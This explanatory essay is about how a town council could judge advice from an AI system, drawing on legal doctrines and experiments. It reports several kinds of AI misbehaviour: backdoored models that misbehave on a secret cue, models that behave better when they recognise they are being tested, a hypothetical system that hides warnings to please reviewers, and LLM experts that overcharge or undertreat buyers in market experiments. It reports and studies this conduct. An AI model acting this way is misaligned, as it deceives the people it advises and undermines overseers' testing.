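A probe for dishonesty has a narrower target than a probe for truth, because it only has to detect when a model says something it represents as false. Researchers can collect examples by telling a model to lie about known facts. In a related 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave on a secret cue, then used simple probes to detect when the models were about to do so. The probes were very accurate, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and dishonesty that arises by accident may look different inside a model.

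Developers already use internal evidence of this kind. Leike says his colleagues examined whether models behaved better in safety tests because they recognised that they were being tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, they traced much of this awareness to one set of training data. After they removed that data, the model was less aware of being tested and behaved better.

### Honest advice can still be wrong

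If these methods worked perfectly, the council could read everything its AI system believed and tell whether the report was honest. But an honest report can still be wrong if the system's beliefs are mistaken.

| What is inside the system | What the report contains | What inspection could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the wells may turn salty | Nothing about the wells | The missing warning |
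| An expectation that reviewers prefer cheap plans | A recommendation to relocate, with other reasons | The hidden motive |
| A mistaken belief that the wells will stay fresh | A statement that the wells are safe | Only that the statement is sincere |
| No connection between the wells and the new site | Nothing about the wells | No warning, because the system never formed one |
| A value of $30,000 for a household's place in its neighbourhood | A recommendation to relocate | The value, but not whether it is right |

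How much inspection helps depends on why a system's reports might be unreliable. Suppose the system hides something important in 5% of its reports, and 20% of its honest reports are wrong. Then 24% of its reports are unreliable. If a perfect honesty check removed all the dishonest ones, 20% of the rest would still be wrong. If the system instead hid something important in 20% of its reports, and 5% of its honest reports were wrong, 24% would again be unreliable, but the check would reduce this to 5%.

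An honest answer is worth more if it comes from a capable system. If the AI system has predicted salt levels in hundreds of wells better than any hydrologist, its sincere opinion about the new site may be the best evidence the council can get. An equally sincere opinion about the thirty-year strategy would have little relevant record to support it.

Inspecting a system's activations helps least with dangers that the system didn't take into account. The activations may help estimate how often the system will produce a rare output, but the chance that a slope collapses depends on the hillside. If the system has no information about an old mine under the slope, no probe of its activations will reveal the mine.

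With value judgments, the council can learn whether the system's stated reasons are its real ones. The council has good reason to reject the $30,000 figure if the system chose it because it predicted that reviewers would like a cheap plan. If the system chose it by weighing what the families would lose, the stated reasons are sincere, but the families can still say that the figure is far too low.

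## What do courts and professions rely on when outcomes settle nothing?

Courts often have to judge advice and decisions when the outcome doesn't show whether they were good. They mostly look at how the person did the work: what she investigated, what she told her client and whether she had a stake in the answer. The rules differ between countries, but American law has a well-known example for each of the coastal town's five questions.

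### Judging the decision instead of the result

Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a company's strategy if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for failing to inform themselves before agreeing to sell the company, even though the price of $55 a share was nearly 50% above the market price. They had approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement or asking for a study of the company's value. In 2009, by contrast, a lower Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to foresee the bank's huge losses on subprime mortgages.

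Trust law takes the same approach to risk. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) is a bill based on a model law for trustees, who manage property for other people. Under it, a trustee's investments are judged by the circumstances at the time of the decision "and not by hindsight". The official comment states that trustees "are not insurers". Kansas adopted the same rule in 2000, and it appears in the Kansas Legislature's *Reviewing compliance* (2019).

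A court that can't use hindsight has to look at what the trustee did. The Maine bill requires trustees to make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, to spread the investments unless they have a good reason not to, and to keep reviewing them. The comments cite a California case in which trustees lent money against undeveloped land without an appraisal and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. It didn't have to work out how risky the loan had been, because anyone could check whether the land had been appraised.

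The bill also abandons the old lists of safe and unsafe investments. Long-term bonds seemed ideal for trusts until inflation exposed a risk nobody had anticipated. A council that kept a list of approved flood defences could make the same mistake.

These rules protect careful people from blame for bad luck, and they may help judges resist outcome bias. But following them doesn't show that a decision was wise, because a board can read every document and still choose a poor strategy.

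### Paying for a lost chance

To win an ordinary negligence case, a claimant has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the defendant's mistake. This is hard to show if a good outcome was already unlikely before the mistake.

In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), the family of a man with lung cancer claimed that a late diagnosis had cut his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so under the ordinary rule the family would have received nothing. Washington's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Courts that accept such claims often multiply the full damages by the lost chance, here 14 percentage points. If the full damages were $1 million, the family would receive $140,000.

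The court never learns whether the delay killed this patient. It relies on survival rates for similar patients to estimate how often such a delay is fatal. Suppose a prompt diagnosis never kills a patient who would have survived a late one. Out of 100 such patients, 61 would die after a prompt diagnosis and 75 after a late one, so the delay causes 14 of the 75 deaths. The chance that the delay killed a patient who died after a late diagnosis is therefore 14/75, or about 19%. If the hospital paid that share of the damages to all 75 families, its total payment would equal full damages for the 14 deaths it caused. But every family would receive the wrong amount, because the hospital owes full damages to 14 of them and nothing to the other 61.

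Some courts reject this approach. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's House of Lords refused compensation to a man whose chance of a cure had fallen from 42% to 25%. Even where courts accept it, the council would need figures for many similar towns, some that received the advice and some that didn't, and it has no data comparable to a hospital's survival tables.

### What an adviser must disclose

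Disclosure rules narrow the list of things a professional can be faulted for omitting. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon hadn't told a young man that his back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that doctors need to disclose only the risks that they know or should know about and that a reasonable patient would consider significant when deciding whether to go ahead.

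People with a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in someone else's interest) may also have to disclose opportunities. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), Meinhard and Salmon shared the profits from a lease on a New York hotel. Shortly before the lease expired, the owner offered Salmon a new one on a larger site, and he took it without telling Meinhard. New York's highest court made Salmon share it. The national fund for sea walls is an opportunity of this kind. But Meinhard could sue only because he found out about the new lease, and the town may never hear of the fund.

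The phrase "should know" usually refers to what a competent colleague would have known, so an adviser may escape blame for something her whole profession overlooks. But in 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for storm losses because their tugs had no radios to receive weather reports, even though tugs did not generally carry them.

### Keeping interested parties away from value judgments

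Trustees have to make value judgments too. If a trust pays a widow an income and will later pass to her children, investments that pay more now may leave less for the children. The Maine Legislature's bill requires the trustee to act only in the beneficiaries' interest and to be impartial between them, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the widow's interests or the children's.

A court can find out whether the trustee had something to gain, even though it can't measure whether she struck the right balance. The comments give the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a second mortgage on her own property. The bill allows second mortgages in general, but this one is wrongful because she owns the property, so the court doesn't have to decide whether it was a good investment.

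There is some evidence that such conflicts affect experts' judgment. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Uwe Dulleck cite a study of Japanese doctors who both prescribed and sold drugs. The profit on each drug influenced what the doctors prescribed, even after the researcher accounted for the patients' health.

The council could similarly refuse advice from a company that also builds sea walls. The families in the low-lying district and future taxpayers are in much the same position as the widow and her children, so the duty of impartiality applies naturally to them. But an adviser with nothing to gain can still give the families too little weight.

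### An experiment with 936 buyers and sellers

The legal rules rest on the assumption that duties change how experts behave. In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published the first large experiment to test that assumption for credence goods.

Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 units and fixed minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 units to the buyer. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Participants played 16 rounds, and the researchers switched four conditions on or off:

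- *Liability* meant that the seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem.
- *Verifiability* meant that the seller could charge only for the treatment she had provided.
- *Reputation* meant that buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they couldn't see how those sellers had treated other people.
- *Competition* meant that buyers could choose among four sellers.

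This gave 16 versions of the market. The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade the participants achieved in each.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

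Liability made by far the biggest difference. Verifiability on its own had no effect, which suggests that asking a mechanic for the old part may not help. The researchers note the irony that two of them had recommended doing this in their 2006 survey. In theory, sellers should have attracted buyers by setting prices that earned the same margin on both treatments, which would have left them no reason to cheat. Only about 4% of the prices they set under verifiability alone did so. Most gave them a higher margin on the cheap treatment, and they provided it to 60% of the buyers with major problems.

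On its own, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before. Competition lowered prices without making sellers more honest. Even with no rules, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

Liability also had limits. Buyers paid about 10% more with it. Sellers who provided the cheap treatment charged for the expensive one 75% of the time, compared with 88% without liability, a difference that could be due to chance. Liability eliminated unsolved problems, which buyers could see, but sellers still inflated bills without buyers being able to tell. No one had to prove a breach, because the experiment didn't let sellers provide too little treatment.

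### Language models as the experts

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports similar markets in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, played the expert. Each market lasted one round. When the same model also played the buyers, all of them approached an expert if the experts were liable, and none did otherwise.

Human buyers were less cautious. Without any rule, 66% approached a human expert, but only 44–50% approached an AI expert trying to maximise its earnings. With liability, about 78% approached each kind. But in two of the three versions with liability, the AI experts earned more than twice as much as the human experts, and their buyers earned about a quarter less.

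In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. The most popular objectives were to maximise the expert's own earnings or the total earnings of both sides. When buyers could see the chosen objective, participation in the market without rules rose from 66% to 80%, and market income rose from 52% to 74% of its maximum. The share of buyers who picked a self-interested system fell from 53% to 11%.

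This suggests that disclosing an adviser's objective could work much like a duty of loyalty. But the buyers could believe the label because the researchers had set the objective themselves. In an ordinary market, somebody would have to check it. A good objective can also still allow overcharging. In the all-AI markets with liability, the model that maximised total earnings overcharged 92% of the time, since an inflated bill moves money from one side to the other without changing the total.

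In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, trade with one another as experts and buyers for 16 rounds. Prices fell, and nearly all the buyers took part from the fourth round on. But experts instructed to maximise their own earnings kept planning to undertreat almost everyone, because the buyers focused more on low prices than on the experts' incentives.

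Reputation had no consistent effect. With self-interested experts, each group of four buyers earned 55 units over the whole game when buyers could recognise the experts, and 160 when they couldn't recognise anyone. Each group would have earned 102 by staying out. With experts that had no stated objective, reputation raised the buyers' earnings from 103 to 184. A council shouldn't assume that a remedy that works among people will work among AI systems, or the reverse.

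### When nobody can prove the harm

All three experiments guaranteed liability, but a real claimant has to prove that someone harmed her. Erlei and Meub note that an expert's fraud or negligence is often impossible to prove.

Suppose a groundwater study would cost the town's adviser $200,000, and skipping it causes $5 million of harm in one town out of ten. The expected harm is $500,000 per town, so the study is worth doing. If every town that suffers could prove its case, the adviser would expect to pay $500,000 for skipping the study, and so would do it. If only one in five could, the adviser would expect to pay $100,000 and would save money by skipping it. A court could correct for this by multiplying the damages by five, but the adviser would then need to have $25 million to pay them. If no town can prove its case, multiplying the damages has no effect because the court never awards any.

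Liability therefore suits some of the five qualities better than others. A deadly landslide is easy to notice, but it may happen after the adviser's company has closed, and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. If the advice changed nothing or gave the families too little weight, it isn't clear what the town would have to prove.

### Putting an AI system through the same procedure

A court examining how an AI system reached a decision has an advantage over one examining a person's decision, because a developer can keep a copy of the system and run it again with one fact changed. Nobody could rerun the Trans Union directors' meeting that way. Suppose the council suspects that the system favoured a particular building company. It could run the system 200 times with the original documents and 200 times with the company's name removed. If the system recommends relocation in 180 runs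 with the name and 120 without it, the name almost certainly made a difference. The test would show the council how removing the name changes the system's advice, but not what would have happened to the town under a different decision.

Such a test requires the developer to have kept the exact version of the system, and the council to have kept its instructions, documents and search results. The test is less informative if the system behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

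The reasons given in the system's records may not be the ones that determined its decision. Long records are also weaker evidence of care when they come from an AI system. A human board has to spend time and money to compile a thick file, but an AI system can write 300 pages of analysis in minutes, whether or not the analysis affected its recommendation. The council can find out whether it did by changing a fact, as in the example of the empty warehouses.

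An AI system also has nothing of its own to lose, whereas a negligent trustee may have to pay damages and an engineer can lose her licence. The Maine Legislature's bill lets trustees delegate investment decisions and frees them from liability for the agent's mistakes if they choose the agent carefully, set suitable terms and regularly review the work. The agent owes the trust reasonable care and is subject to the state's courts. This requires a person or company that someone can sue, so the AI system's developer or supplier would have to take the agent's place.

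According to the comments to the bill, a trustee also couldn't prudently sign a contract that left the trust without recourse against reckless mismanagement. By the same reasoning, the council shouldn't accept terms of service that exclude all liability for bad advice. Suppliers willing to accept liability would probably charge more, and some might refuse to advise towns.

One flaw can also affect every copy of a system at once. Suppose 1,000 towns each hire a different engineer, and each engineer has an independent 1% chance of making a ruinous mistake. An insurer should expect about ten claims and will hardly ever see more than twenty. If all the towns use the same AI system, and there is a 1% chance that it contains a ruinous flaw, the average is still ten claims, but the insurer will receive either none or 1,000, and few insurers could pay 1,000. On the other hand, once somebody finds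 the flaw, the developer can correct it in every copy, while no profession can correct a bad habit in all its members at once.

Comparing an adviser with competent colleagues is also less informative when they share an AI system. If every town's adviser uses the same model, they might all fail to mention salt in the wells, and the omission will look like normal practice.

### Limiting what depends on the advice

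The council can reduce the damage the advice would do if it were bad, instead of trying to establish whether it is good. It can do this in several ways, each with a drawback.

**Reversible steps.** The council could move 20 of the 200 households first and wait five years before deciding about the rest. Suppose the wait costs $3 million in flood damage and repairs to the old wall. If the wells on the new site turn salty, moving 20 households again would cost $4 million, compared with $40 million for all 200. The trial would save $36 million in that case, so it is worth its cost if the council thinks the chance of salty wells is above about 8%. But if the salt takes ten years to arrive, the town will have spent the $3 million without learning whether the wells will fail. Drilling a few test wells closer to the sea might give an earlier warning.

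The council could cap the stakes of any judgment it can't check by letting no more than 50 households depend on it. It could set this cap without knowing how likely a disaster is. Moving only 50 households, at $200,000 each, and building the $60 million wall for the others would cost $70 million, which is $30 million more than moving everyone. The council could instead move all 200 households to four separate sites, each below a different slope. If the slopes are equally risky and fail independently, the expected number of households hit by a landslide is the same as at a single site. The town would be about four times as likely to suffer a landslide but very unlikely to lose every home at once. The council would also have to build four sets of roads and pipes, and the move would break up the old neighbourhood even more.

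**Independent advisers.** The comments to the Maine bill describe an investor who owned only international oil shares during the embargo of 1973. She was taking a risk that brought no extra expected return, because she could have reduced it by also buying shares in other industries. A council that takes all its advice from one AI system is in a similar position. It could reduce its risk by also consulting a local hydrologist, a system from another company and some long-standing residents, as long as they don't all rely on the same data. The council would have to pay for the extra work and wait for it, and it might end up with three conflicting recommendations.

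The system could report that relocation saves $100,000 per household and leave the council or the residents to decide whether that is enough. Under traditional trust law, beneficiaries can excuse a trustee from her duties, but only if they are all capable of deciding and nobody has misinformed them. The second condition matters here because the families can't make a good choice if the report left out the wells. It is also hard to decide who should choose. If the families have a veto and use it, later taxpayers lose $20 million, and many of them are too young to vote or not yet born.

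### Decisions that cannot be staged

When a storm is due tomorrow, the council can't test an evacuation on a tenth of the district, but it can make the value judgment in advance. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million, and the council decides that it would be worth $50 million to have the district empty during a flood. It should then evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. The AI system only has to supply the probability, and the council can check its probabilities against what happens over many storms. But at a 2% chance, 49 out of 50 evacuations will be false alarms, and people may stop obeying the order.

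A decision that comes only once is harder. Suppose the national government offers to pay the full $40 million for relocation, but only if all 200 households move to the same site within a year. The council can't run a trial or move only some of the households, but it still has time to drill into the slope, consult a second adviser and let the residents vote. Suppose also that a failed relocation would cost the town $400 million. The council should then refuse the offer if it thinks the chance of failure is above 10%, but it may have no reliable way to tell 5% from 15%. Refusing also means relying on uncertain advice, because the families would then depend on the old sea wall and on whoever judged it safe.
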